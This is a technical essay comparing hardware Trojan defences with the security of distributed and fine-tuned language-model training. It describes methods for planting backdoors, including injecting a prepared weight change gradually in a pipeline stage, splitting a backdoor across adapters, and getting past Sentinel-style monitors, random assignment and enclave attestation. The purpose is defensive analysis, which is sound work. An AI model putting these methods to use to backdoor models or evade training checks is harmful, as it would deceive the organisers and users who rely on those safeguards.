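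The comparison between circuits and weights mostly fails once a program has flagged something. Each gate has a truth table, so an engineer can trace a flagged wire back to its inputs and determine what makes it switch. FANCI's developers identified the function of the hidden circuits by hand in this way. A weight's value, however, has no meaning apart from the millions of others that contribute to the same result. Nearly every neuron affects the output slightly, so there is no clear equivalent of a control value close to zero. Autoencoder features are an attempt to provide units that have meaning individually, but the inspector has to test any interpretation of them.

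Formal checks carry over to trained weights only for properties that a developer can define exactly. Proving that a model never helps with a harmful request would require an exact definition of harm that covered every possible text. Researchers can prove narrower statements about small networks, such as that changing each pixel by less than a fixed amount won't change how the network classifies an image, but a visible patch could still act as a trigger. It is easy and worthwhile to confirm that a delivered adapter changes only the layers it is supposed to change and that its file contains no executable code, but these checks don't test what the new weights do.

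### Harmless parts that become harmful together

Developers often combine adapters from several suppliers, or merge models by averaging their weights. If W₀ is the base model and two adapters add the changes A and B, the combined model has the weights W₀ + A + B. Because neural networks are non-linear, the adapters' effects on the model's behaviour don't simply add. For example, a neuron might output max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the two adapters' contributions. If each contributes 0.6 when a trigger is present, the neuron outputs 0 with either adapter alone but 0.2 with both. Later layers could turn that small signal into a different answer.

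An attacker could therefore split a backdoor between two adapters and publish them under different names. Each would pass every test of its behaviour, because neither contains a working backdoor. The attacker may need to supply only one adapter, designed to become harmful only when combined with a popular one made by somebody honest. Merging by averaging halves each model's changes, so the attacker would have to make them larger in advance. HAMLOCK similarly splits a backdoor between a model and a chip.

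Harm can also arise without an attacker. One adapter might make a model slightly less likely to refuse requests, and another might teach it advanced chemistry. Each could be acceptable alone, but a model with both might give dangerous answers.

Testing every combination of adapters quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. Twenty adapters form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations in total, even before varying the strength of each adapter. A developer who uses one fixed combination can assemble and test it, but a website that lets users combine adapters freely can't test every combination they might choose.

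Chip designers face the same difficulty when they inspect a design block by block. Zhang and colleagues warn that anyone who divides a circuit for inspection must also verify the connections between the parts. A finished chip's blocks stay the same, but a user can add another adapter to a model at any time, after which the earlier test results no longer apply.

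## Split manufacturing and dividing a model among workers

Testing and inspection begin after a possible attacker has finished working on a component. Split manufacturing is used earlier, to keep the foundry from learning enough about a chip to place a useful Trojan in it. Pipeline parallelism also gives each worker only part of a model, so it may seem to offer similar protection.

### Transistors from one foundry, wiring from another

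A chip's transistors lie under a stack of metal layers that contain the wires. Short wires between neighbouring gates mostly run in the lower layers, and long wires between distant parts of the chip run in the upper ones. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lower metal layers, and a trusted foundry adds the upper layers.

The trusted foundry can be an older, cheaper one, because the upper wires are thicker and further apart. In the 45 nm process described by Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013), wires repeat every 130 nm in the lowest metal layer and every 1,600 nm in the top one. They put the cost of owning an advanced foundry at $5 billion in 2015, more than many design companies could afford. The half-finished wafers are thin, however, and may crack on the way to the second foundry, which then has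 to align its wires with the layers below.

*Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) describes the first foundry's view of the chip as a "sea of largely unconnected gates". The foundry can tell a NAND gate from an inverter, but a processor contains thousands of identical NAND gates, and perhaps only a few of them help decide whether a program has full privileges. A Trojan that grants those privileges has to connect to the right few. The foundry could still sabotage the chip blindly, for example by thinning wires so that they wear out early.

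Split manufacturing fails if the two foundries cooperate. It also provides no evidence that the transistor layers are free of Trojans. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu mention a proposal in which the designer gets such evidence by adding a set of upper layers used only to test what the first foundry made.

### k-security

The foundry may already have the chip's netlist, for example because the processor is open-source. It then only has to match the gates in the layout to those in the netlist. *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) proposed a measure of security against this stronger attacker.

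Let G be the complete netlist and H the part of the circuit that the foundry sees. A consistent match φ pairs every gate in G with a different gate of the same type in H, such that every wire in H corresponds to a wire in G. A gate u is k-secure if there are k consistent matches φ₁, …, φₖ for which φ₁(u), …, φₖ(u) are all different gates. The layout is k-secure if every gate in G is k-secure.

In the chain of four gates N₁ → I₁ → N₂ → I₂, each N is a NAND gate and each I is an inverter. The output of I₂ determines whether a program has full privileges. If the foundry sees all three wires, it can match the gates to the design in only one way, so it can find I₂ immediately. If the designer moves the wire between I₁ and N₂ into the upper layers, the foundry sees two separate pairs, each a NAND gate followed by an inverter. Either pair could be the second one in the chain, so every gate is 2-secure.

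An attacker who picks one inverter has a 50% chance of choosing I₂. With k candidates, the chance is 1/k. The attacker can instead put a Trojan at all k candidates, but this makes the Trojan k times as large and easier to detect by its power use, and the unwanted copies may disturb other parts of the chip.

Hiding the other two wires wouldn't raise k in this example, because the circuit has only two gates of each type. A high k requires many gates of the same type and enough hidden wires to make those gates' surroundings look alike. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu report that later researchers added gates and wires to reach a higher k than the original circuit allowed.

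The definition covers only gate types and wires, but the foundry also sees where each gate is. If the two pairs in the example sit side by side, with the output of one facing the input of the other, the attacker can probably guess the order. According to the same overview, Xu and colleagues used patterns in the layout to challenge the guarantee k-security was supposed to give.

### Guessing the hidden wires

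Other attackers start without a netlist and try to reconstruct it from the layout. Design software makes this easier because it places connected gates close together to keep wires short and signals fast. Rajendran and colleagues used this in their proximity attack, which connects each unconnected pin to the nearest plausible partner.

The attack first excludes impossible partners for each pin. An input must connect to an output, each pin normally has only one partner, and a connection must not create a loop of gates without a memory element. The one-partner rule alone reduces the number of possible circuits with N missing wires from 2 to the power N² to N!, or from about 10³⁰ to 3.6 million for ten wires. The attack then chooses among the remaining partners by distance. In the smallest test circuit, one pin lay 1 unit from one chip input and 1.41 units from another, and the nearer input was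 the correct partner.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the attack on nine small ISCAS circuits, each divided into two blocks. The hidden wires connected the blocks to each other and to the chip's inputs and outputs. On average, the attack recovered 96% of these connections. For most circuits, fewer than 6% of the reconstructed design's output bits were wrong.

One defence is to swap pins so that the nearest partner is often the wrong one. The swaps were chosen to try to make half of the output bits wrong, because if every bit were wrong, the attacker could invert them all. Most circuits needed fewer than 20 swaps, although one needed 72. The attack still recovered 87% of the connections, but on average 42% of the output bits were now wrong.

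This is a good result against someone who wants to copy the chip, since the copy wouldn't work. It is weaker against Trojans, because an attacker who wants to alter one signal needs only the connections near that signal. If the Trojan depends on three hidden connections, and each guess has an independent 87% chance of being right, the attacker gets all three right 66% of the time, compared with 88% without the defence.

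Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing*, an extended version of a 2016 conference paper, improved the attack and applied it to designs that are not divided into blocks. Their method also uses timing, how much current each gate can supply, and the direction in which a loose wire points. It treats the problem as a network flow, choosing the complete set of connections with the lowest total penalty instead of settling them one at a time. Suppose output A is 1 unit from input 1 and 2 units from input 2, while output B is 1.5 and 5 units away. An attacker who starts with the shortest connection joins A to 1, which leaves B with a 5-unit wire, for a total length of 6. Joining A to 2 and B to 1 gives a total of 3.5, which is more likely to be what the design software did.

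*Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues, 2017) responded to this attack, which had left most earlier defences insecure. Knechtel, Yu and colleagues (2021) later trained a neural network to guess the wires, and on average it made 12 to 21% more correct connections than the network-flow attack.

Defenses have improved too. In one method that Patnaik helped develop, the designer moves many wires into the upper layers, and the network-flow attack recovered none of the protected connections. Larger circuits are also harder to reconstruct. As of 2019, Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu knew of no attack that had recovered every missing connection in a large design.

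The cost of these defences depends mainly on where the chip is split. If the first foundry makes only the lowest metal layer, it sees almost no wiring, but the trusted foundry must make wires spaced 140 nm apart and needs nearly the same equipment as the first. If the split comes above the sixth layer, the trusted foundry has to make wires no closer than 800 nm apart, but the first foundry sees most of the connections. Sengupta and colleagues found that randomising gate positions worked best with a split at the lowest layer. According to Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, this method scales poorly and adds considerable cost to larger designs.

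### Filling the gaps in a layout

A designer can also try to leave the foundry no room for a Trojan. Layouts normally have gaps between cells, where an attacker can put extra gates. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested this approach with a contest in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2024). Four teams with 23 designers in total hardened the layouts of six encryption circuits, and three attackers tried to insert 36 Trojans that would leak data, corrupt it or waste power. The circuits used a 7 nm design kit made for academic research and were not manufactured.

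The contest didn't test split manufacturing, because the attackers saw the complete layouts. They also received a list of the registers that held sensitive data, the kind of information split manufacturing is meant to withhold. The results therefore show how well a designer can protect a chip when the foundry already knows where to attack.

The defenders shrank the circuits, moved cells closer together, and filled gaps with buffers, which only repeat a signal. The contest rules forbade ordinary filler cells because an attacker can delete them without affecting the chip. On a circuit called CAST, the winning team eliminated every gap of 20 or more adjacent cell positions, which the organisers counted as exploitable. Two of the attackers' methods failed on this layout, but their most aggressive method added a data-leaking Trojan without breaking any manufacturing rules. It first removed unnecessary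 buffers and shrank oversized gates, then rearranged the existing cells around the Trojan's cells.

The aggressive method inserted every Trojan into every protected layout, but most of the resulting layouts broke rules about timing or the spacing of wires and cells. Even one broken spacing rule can make a chip impossible to manufacture. During the contest, only one of the 108 combinations of Trojan and layout for the top three teams broke no rules. After the attackers improved their methods, 18 broke none, including nine of the winning team's 36. The other 90 still broke manufacturing rules, though an attacker might repair some of them by hand, as the defenders had done with their own layouts.

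Knechtel and colleagues conclude that even highly optimised layouts retain some exploitable weaknesses. The contest is good evidence against earlier researchers' claim that no Trojan would fit in a sufficiently dense layout. It does not show whether the altered chips would have passed later tests, because the attackers did not design their Trojans to avoid detection.

### What an organiser would have to hide

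Like the first foundry, a pipeline worker has only one part of the system. Gensyn warns that people may therefore wrongly assume a single worker in the middle of the pipeline is harmless. The pipeline backdoor succeeded because the attacker knew which stage it would hold and knew the public base model.

Ersoy and colleagues prepared the backdoor before the shared run began. They took a copy of the base model, froze all the stages except the attacker's, and trained that stage to produce harmful answers when the trigger was present. Subtracting the original weights gave the change the attacker needed:

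Δ = θ_backdoored − θ_base.

During the run, the attacker added a tenth of Δ to its own weights every 25 steps, so the whole change was in place after 250 steps. Computing Δ also required the other stages, because stage 2 receives its error signal through them. The attacker was in the same position as a foundry that already has the netlist. To prevent an attacker from computing Δ in advance, the organiser would have to hide the base weights, the worker's position or the data.

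Hiding the base weights would help most, but it is often impossible because volunteers usually fine-tune models that are already public. Even if the base model is private, each worker must have the weights of its own stage, so workers who cooperate can pool them. If a run starts from random weights and the organiser publishes checkpoints, the attacker could wait for one and use it to prepare.

A worker's position is hard to hide from the worker. In fine-tuning, it can compare its weights with each layer of the public model and find the match immediately. In a run from scratch, the timing could reveal its position. If each of four stages takes one second for a forward pass and two for a backward pass, a worker in stage 3 would receive its gradient three seconds after sending its activations, and a worker in stage 2 would wait six seconds. Network delays would vary, but the worker could average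 over thousands of batches. Even if the position were hidden, the attacker could still prepare a separate Δ for each middle stage. A pipeline of 16 stages has 14 of these, so this would take 14 training runs instead of one.

Hiding the shared run's data wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the attacker prepared the backdoor with a public set of harmful questions and answers instead.

Secrecy protects a chip better than a model divided among workers, for two reasons. First, a gate's role depends on its connections, which the designer can withhold, while a stage's role depends mostly on its weights, which the worker must have. Second, a chip attacker has to pick the right inverter, while a backdoor may work from several different stages. Ersoy and colleagues chose the second stage only as an example of an intermediate one. If most of the others would work as well, hiding which stage a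 worker holds gives little protection.

### Filling in a hidden part from a public model

Finished models that companies install on customers' devices provide more direct evidence of how much secrecy remains when a defender hides only part of a model. The companies want to prevent these models from being copied. A trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that the device's owner can't read, could protect the entire model but would make it up to 50 times slower. Several research groups have therefore proposed keeping only part of the model there and running the rest on ordinary hardware.

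In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five such designs. Four of them respectively hid the last layer, the first four layers, the 1% of weights with the largest values, and a random 20% of the layers. The fifth hid the non-linear operations and disguised the remaining weights by transforming and reordering them. The attacker combined the exposed part with public information, such as pre-trained models, and then trained the result on the protected model's outputs for a limited number of queries.

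When part of the model was hidden, the stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was hidden. When nothing was hidden, they were 4.24 times as accurate. Hiding part of the model therefore removed only about 10 to 15% of the advantage an attacker gained from seeing all of it.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the companies would have trained the model before dividing it, so private information would already have spread through all the weights. They propose dividing the model first. The public model stays unchanged on the ordinary hardware, and all private training goes into small additional pieces in the secure area. This protected the model as well as hiding all of it would have, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier designs.

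These experiments measured theft rather than sabotage, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often a pipeline backdoor would succeed. But the attackers in both used a public model to fill in the parts they could not see, which suggests that dividing a model gives little secrecy when a closely related model is public.

The reverse order might also help an organiser who fine-tunes a public model. Strangers could run the model's unchanged layers while the organiser trained small additions on its own machines. The organiser would then combine the additions with a clean public copy of the model. A worker who altered the weights it was given would not affect that copy, although it could still corrupt the training of the additions by sending false activations or gradients. Nobody has tested this arrangement against a backdoor, and it works only if the additions are small enough for the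 organiser to train.

### Assigning workers at random

Even if an organiser can't hide the model, it can decide which worker gets which stage. Sentinel, the monitor described earlier, needs more than half of the workers at every stage to be honest. With eight workers per stage, four attackers who choose the same stage can violate this requirement. If the organiser assigns workers at random, the attackers will probably end up in different stages.

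Dolatabadi and colleagues prove how many malicious workers a random assignment can tolerate. Suppose a run has p stages with d workers each, and b of the dp workers are malicious. With probability at least 1 − ε, every stage has fewer than d/2 malicious workers if

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

The first term is half of all the workers, and the second is a margin for unlucky draws. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random draws. A stage has b/p malicious workers on average, so it can receive t = d/2 − b/p more before it loses its honest majority. The probability that a given stage loses its majority is at most exp(−2t²/d). The probability that at least one of the p stages does is at most p times this bound, and setting p·exp(−2t²/d) equal to ε gives the limit on b.

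The table shows what the lemma guarantees for 16 stages and a 1% chance of failure.

| Workers per stage | Workers in total | Malicious workers allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | No guarantee | – |
| 16 | 256 | 5 | 2% |
| 32 | 512 | 82 | 16% |
| 64 | 1,024 | 266 | 26% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 676 | 33% |

For eight workers per stage, the formula gives 64 − 87 = −23, so it guarantees nothing, but such a run can still be safe. Three attackers can never make up half of a stage of eight. Counting the possible assignments directly shows that with eight attackers among the 128 workers, the chance that any stage loses its honest majority is below 0.7%. With nine, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.2%.

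At this size, a quarter is far too many malicious workers for random assignment. If 32 of the 128 workers were malicious, each stage would have about an 11% chance of receiving at least four, and the chance of this happening in at least one stage would be about 84%. In Sentinel's main experiments, a quarter of the workers were malicious, but the researchers placed exactly two in every stage. The experiments therefore show how Sentinel performs when attackers are evenly spread, but they didn't test whether random assignment would spread them evenly. The same is true of the run with 256 workers, where 96 were malicious and the lemma would have allowed five.

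The guarantee also covers only one draw. Volunteers join and leave, and each new assignment is another draw that can fail. If an organiser made 100 independent draws, each with a 1% chance of failure, there would be a 63% chance that at least one failed. The organiser can compensate by choosing a smaller ε. With 128 workers per stage and a 0.01% chance of failure per draw, the lemma still allows for 580 attackers, compared with 676.

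Attackers must also be unable to influence the draw. An attacker who dislikes their assigned stage could keep disconnecting and rejoining under new names until they drew a better stage. The organiser could prevent this by making it expensive to join, or by assigning newcomers in groups from a waiting list. In the lemma, each machine is one worker, so an attacker who registers 700 machines counts as 700 malicious workers. Even an honest majority may not be enough if the attackers coordinate. In one of Sentinel's tests, false alarms rose significantly once more than 60% of the malicious workers acted at the same time.

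Random assignment offers less protection against a prepared backdoor than against sabotage. An attacker who has a separate Δ for every middle stage can use the one that matches the stage it is assigned. The honest workers at that stage help only if someone compares their results with the attacker's and the comparison reveals the change. Nobody has tested whether it would.

Moving workers to new stages during the run might help more. If the organiser had moved everyone after 100 steps, the attacker in the pipeline experiment would have added only 40% of its change. It could not just have added the rest sooner, because the validation loss jumped when a cruder version of the attack added the whole change at once. An attacker could still leave partial changes in several stages, and it is unclear whether these would combine into a working backdoor. Frequent moves are also slow over home internet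 connections. In Agora's model, one of seven stages has about 1.2 billion weights, or 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes more than three minutes to download at 100 megabits per second.

### Keeping the ends of the pipeline in trusted hands

Random assignment can't cover the first and last layers, which Dolatabadi and colleagues reserve for honest workers. Ersoy and colleagues left the first and last stages out of their attack because a worker there can attack in other ways, such as changing the prompts directly.

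Keeping these layers on trusted machines can be expensive. In a pipeline of 16 equal stages with eight workers each, the organiser would have to provide or vet 16 of the 128 machines. With four stages, it would have to provide or vet half the machines. It could reduce the cost by giving the end stages only one layer each, but those machines would then have less work and might sit idle waiting for the middle stages.

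## Small trusted verifiers, secure hardware and proofs of computation

An organiser who can't afford to run much of a pipeline on trusted machines may still own one or two. A chip company is in a similar position if the only foundry it trusts is twenty years behind. Both could use their trusted hardware to check the untrusted hardware if checking a result takes much less work than producing it. Recomputation doesn't meet this condition, since repeating a step takes as much work as doing it the first time.

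### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a pair of ASICs, which are chips made for one particular task. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, the prover, and a trusted foundry makes a slow one, the verifier. For every input, the prover returns an output and responds to random challenges about how it computed that output. The verifier rejects the output if the responses are inconsistent. A Trojan that changes the output will almost certainly cause the check to fail, so nobody has to find the Trojan in the prover.

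The questions use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier confirm a long sum without adding it up. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, and the prover claims that the four values of f when x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The prover sends g₁(x₁) = f(x₁, 0) + f(x₁, 1) = 2 + 7x₁. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes g₁(5) = 37.
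3. The prover sends g₂(x₂) = f(5, x₂) = 11 + 15x₂. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and checks that g₂(4) and f(5, 4) are both 71.

A prover that claimed 12 would have to send a false g₁ to pass step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false g₁ would almost certainly have the wrong value at the verifier's random point. The prover would then have to send a false g₂ as well, and step 4 would probably expose it. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

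Wahby and colleagues write the computation as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. The protocol turns a claim about one layer's results into a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the input, which the verifier knows. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations and a 61-bit prime, a wrong output has less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of passing, however much computing power the prover has.

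The guarantee covers only the output. A Trojan could still leak a key by radio, for example, so Wahby and colleagues assume that whoever assembles the system isolates the prover from everything except the verifier.

### When the pair saves anything

Answering the verifier's questions takes a lot of computation. In earlier systems, the prover did at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself required. The prover and verifier chips are worth building only if together they use fewer resources than running the computation directly on a trusted chip.

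The technology gap between the foundries can make up for the extra work. As a rule of thumb, a circuit's area shrinks with the square of its smallest feature and its energy use with the cube. Going from 350 nm to 7 nm would therefore reduce area by a factor of 2,500 and energy use by a factor of 125,000.

Wahby and colleagues compared the energy use of such a pair with that of a 350 nm chip working alone. For the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, the pair broke even at about 1,000 points and was two to three times as efficient on larger inputs. For an operation used in elliptic-curve encryption, it was about twice as efficient when it ran several hundred copies in parallel. The pair was less competitive on manufacturing cost. The figures come from simulations and a cost model, since the researchers didn't have the chips made.

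They concluded that the pair saves money only if the foundries' technology is more than a decade apart and the task consists of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. Anyone who trusts a modern processor would probably do better to run the task on it.

The comparison also left out the work of preparing data in advance for the verifier's questions. The design assumes that the verifier's operator regularly receives this data on a preloaded hard drive. A follow-up by Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, calls this assumption "preposterous" and counts the preparation. Its new design, Giraffe, broke even on energy at about 30 parallel copies of a computation, but still needed a large gap between the foundries.

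Training fits these conditions badly. Giraffe could handle about 80 million operations at once, but running one text forward through a single layer of the small model used to test Sentinel takes about 30 billion. Neural networks also contain comparisons and other non-linear steps, which are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. Finally, an organiser's own computer is rarely a decade older than the workers' machines.

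### A checker between processor and memory

A trusted component can be much simpler if it checks only one kind of misbehaviour. Palumbo and Salvador (2025), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules*, placed a small checker between a processor and its program memory to catch Trojans that make the processor run the wrong instructions. The researchers trust the foundry and their own design team, but not the vendor of the processor core.

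When someone installs a program, the checker computes a few check bits from each instruction and its address, and stores them. Whenever the processor fetches an instruction, the checker computes the bits again and raises an alarm if they differ from the stored ones. On an FPGA, the checker needed less than 1% as much logic as the processor and didn't slow it down.

Palumbo and Salvador imitated Trojans by making 10,000 random changes for each test. They report a detection rate of 100%, but their results show that the checker missed 0.17% of the attacks that altered an instruction (0.44% on one of the five programs). It caught every attack that sent the processor to an address outside the program, and raised no false alarms.

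A real attacker would choose changes deliberately, not at random. The checker stores 22 check bits for each 32-bit instruction, so many instructions share the same bits, and a vendor who knew the design could substitute one that passes. The checker also doesn't check what the processor does with a correct instruction. A pipeline monitor with the same limits could confirm that a worker had loaded the right program and batch, but it wouldn't detect a false gradient.

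### Checking a matrix product

Nearly all the work in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, and there is a very cheap way to check it, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a worker has to multiply these matrices, where a semicolon separates the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8].

The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the worker returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (3, 2), and computes both sides of A(Br) = Cr:

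- Br = (27, 37), so A(Br) = (101, 229).
- Cr = (101, 231).

The second entries differ, so C is wrong. The verifier multiplied a matrix by a vector three times and never computed AB. For n × n matrices, this takes 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ to compute AB by the ordinary method. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

The check never rejects a correct product, but it can miss an incorrect one if the errors cancel. If a row of C contains the errors e₁ and e₂, the verifier misses them only if e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ = 0. When e₂ isn't zero, at most one value of r₂ makes this true for any given r₁. If the verifier draws each random number from a million possibilities, the chance of missing an error is at most one in a million, and a second random vector reduces this bound to one in 10¹².

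The worker must not know r before it returns C. If it knew that r = (3, 2), it could add 2 to the first entry of a row of C and subtract 3 from the second, and the errors would cancel in the product Cr.

### Slalom, and what training adds

In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) used Freivalds' check to speed up neural networks that run in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. A GPU would have run the networks at least 50 times as fast as their enclave, which was part of an Intel processor. They had an untrusted GPU in the same machine compute the matrix products, while the enclave checked those products and computed the non-linear steps. In the image classifier VGG16, the non-linear steps accounted for only about 1.5% of the computation.

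The check needs exact arithmetic. A(Br) and Cr are equal in theory, but rounding makes the computed results differ slightly even if the worker is honest. Fixing the order of additions, as Verde does, wouldn't help, because the two results come from different calculations. Accepting small differences would let a dishonest worker make small changes undetected. Tramèr and Boneh therefore multiplied every input and weight by 256, rounded to whole numbers, and computed modulo a prime just below 2²⁴. This reduced the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With two random vectors per layer, a GPU had less than one chance in 22 billion of getting the enclave to accept a wrong result in a 50-layer network.

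Slalom ran 6 to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone, but slower than an unprotected GPU. Part of the gain came because a trained network's weights W don't change, so the enclave can compute Ws once for a secret vector s and reuse the result. The enclave then needs only about one multiplication for each input and output of a layer.

During training, the weights change at every step, so the enclave would have to recompute Ws each time. The backward pass also consists mainly of matrix products, which Freivalds' check can verify in principle, but Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. They expected it to need very large batches to spread the overhead. The weights also change so much in size that a fixed scale such as 256 would not work.

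The distance between worker and verifier is a further obstacle for volunteer runs. Checking VGG16 required the enclave and the GPU to exchange more than 50 megabytes per image, which is manageable inside one machine. A pipeline worker normally sends only the results of its last layer, but for Freivalds' check it would have to send the verifier the inputs and outputs of every matrix product in its stage.

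### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A cryptographic proof avoids this traffic. The worker computes a short proof that it carried out the training step correctly, and anyone can check the proof in seconds or less. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else, such as the weights or the training text. Zero-knowledge proofs would help with data-parallel workers that train on private data, because a verifier can't repeat their steps.

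The worker first commits to the weights and data by publishing a fingerprint of them, so it can't change them later. It then must show that every number in the computation follows from earlier ones. It uses the sumcheck protocol for the matrix products. For non-linear functions, it proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs. Existing systems convert the model to whole numbers first, as Slalom does.

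Early systems handled only small networks. *zkDL* (2023) proved an update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second. Kaizen (2024) took about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier, but it also merged the proofs of successive steps into one short proof.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles models with up to 13 billion weights by proving only the training of adapters. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, while the base model stays fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days.

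*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times of 17 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31 seconds for a larger one. But Xia and colleagues list its base model's size as not reported, so the figures aren't comparable with zkLoRA's.

Proving a training run that updates all of a model's weights would be much harder, because the worker would need a new commitment to the weights after each step. zkLoRA kept the base model fixed, so it needed only one commitment to that model, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. Memory is also a constraint, since proving one adapter step for a model with 7 billion weights used 2.9 terabytes in total. This fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handled one layer at a time.

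Proofs for finished models have improved faster. zkLLM needed about 0.39 seconds per token to prove the forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues cite a newer system, Attestable, that takes 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds by revealing only a few randomly chosen parts of the computation (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026). Their check gives a weaker guarantee, which they consider suitable when clients send many queries and a cheating provider would face penalties.

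### Proving the result instead of the steps

Proving every training step takes work proportional to the length of the run, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. The developer can't tune the model to the text because the commitment comes first.

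Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. They added up measurements of the main operations and didn't time a complete proof.

This proof is of little use against backdoors, which barely change the loss on ordinary text. The auditor may choose a safety test instead, but the test would still have to include the trigger to reveal the backdoor.

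A proof of every training step would catch a worker who added a prepared change to its weights, as in the pipeline attack. But like recomputation, it wouldn't show that the training was harmless, because the training text could be poisoned, and with zero-knowledge proofs the organiser couldn't look at that text.

### Attested hardware

An enclave can provide evidence about a computation with far less extra work. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip computes a hash of the program's code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets a remote organiser confirm which program is running and that the machine's owner can't alter it. The organiser still has to know that the program is harmless, because the enclave would also produce a valid attestation for a program that plants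 a backdoor.

Recent data-centre GPUs, starting with Nvidia's H100, can also run in such a protected mode. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way in and out. For a large language model answering questions on one GPU, the slowdown is typically a few percent. Training across many GPUs can slow down more because the GPUs exchange much more data. Consumer graphics cards, which most of Agora's volunteers used, generally lack this mode.

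Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed AFTUNE, a system for which the only secure hardware needed is ordinary processors with enclaves. A cloud provider fine-tunes a model on its usual GPUs and divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. It saves the numbers at the edges of each block and sends the client their hashes. The client later picks blocks at random, and an enclave at the provider recomputes them. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the provider can't swap in different numbers between them.

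Because the client checks blocks at random, it would probably miss a single altered block unless it checked most of them. AFTUNE also tolerates rounding differences between GPUs and enclaves, so small, gradual changes could go undetected, as with Proof-of-Learning.

### Attacks by the machine's owner

Jin and colleagues do not study attacks on the enclave itself. These attacks are a serious concern for a training run because the suspect often owns the machine.

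In TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, researchers with physical access to a server used less than $1,000 of equipment to record the encrypted traffic between its processor and memory. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys from protected programs on Intel and AMD processors. Some of these keys sign Intel's attestations, and anyone who has one can make an unprotected program appear to run in an enclave. The researchers also used forged attestations to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, which relies on the processor's enclave.

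Intel and AMD don't design their enclaves to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable for a company that rents machines in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers, but these enclaves are a poor basis for trusting a stranger who keeps the machine at home and can open the case.

Attested hardware also brings back the problem of the untrusted foundry, since a Trojan in the secure chip could leak the signing key or accept a false program. The dopant-level Trojan designed for Intel's random number generator would be especially damaging in such a chip, because predictable random numbers can make secret keys guessable. An organiser who uses enclaves to avoid trusting workers therefore has to trust the chip's designer, its IP vendors and its foundry.

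Cryptographic proofs reduce this dependence. Checking a proof takes so little computation that an organiser could do it on several computers, including old ones, with chips from different manufacturers. A Trojan in one computer could make it accept a false proof, but the others would reject it.

### Checking a rival's data centre

Two governments that agreed to limit AI training would face the same problems on a larger scale. Each would want to know what the other's data centres were doing without revealing its own models. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in 2023 in which AI chips would occasionally store a hash of the weights they were working on, and their owners would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the owner to show that each hash came from a declared run. If 5% of the chips had worked on a secret run, inspecting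 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Advocates argue that governments won't accept limits on AI unless they can tell whether their rivals comply. They also regard chips as practical to monitor, because the largest training runs need thousands of them and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors can compare hashes without seeing the weights.

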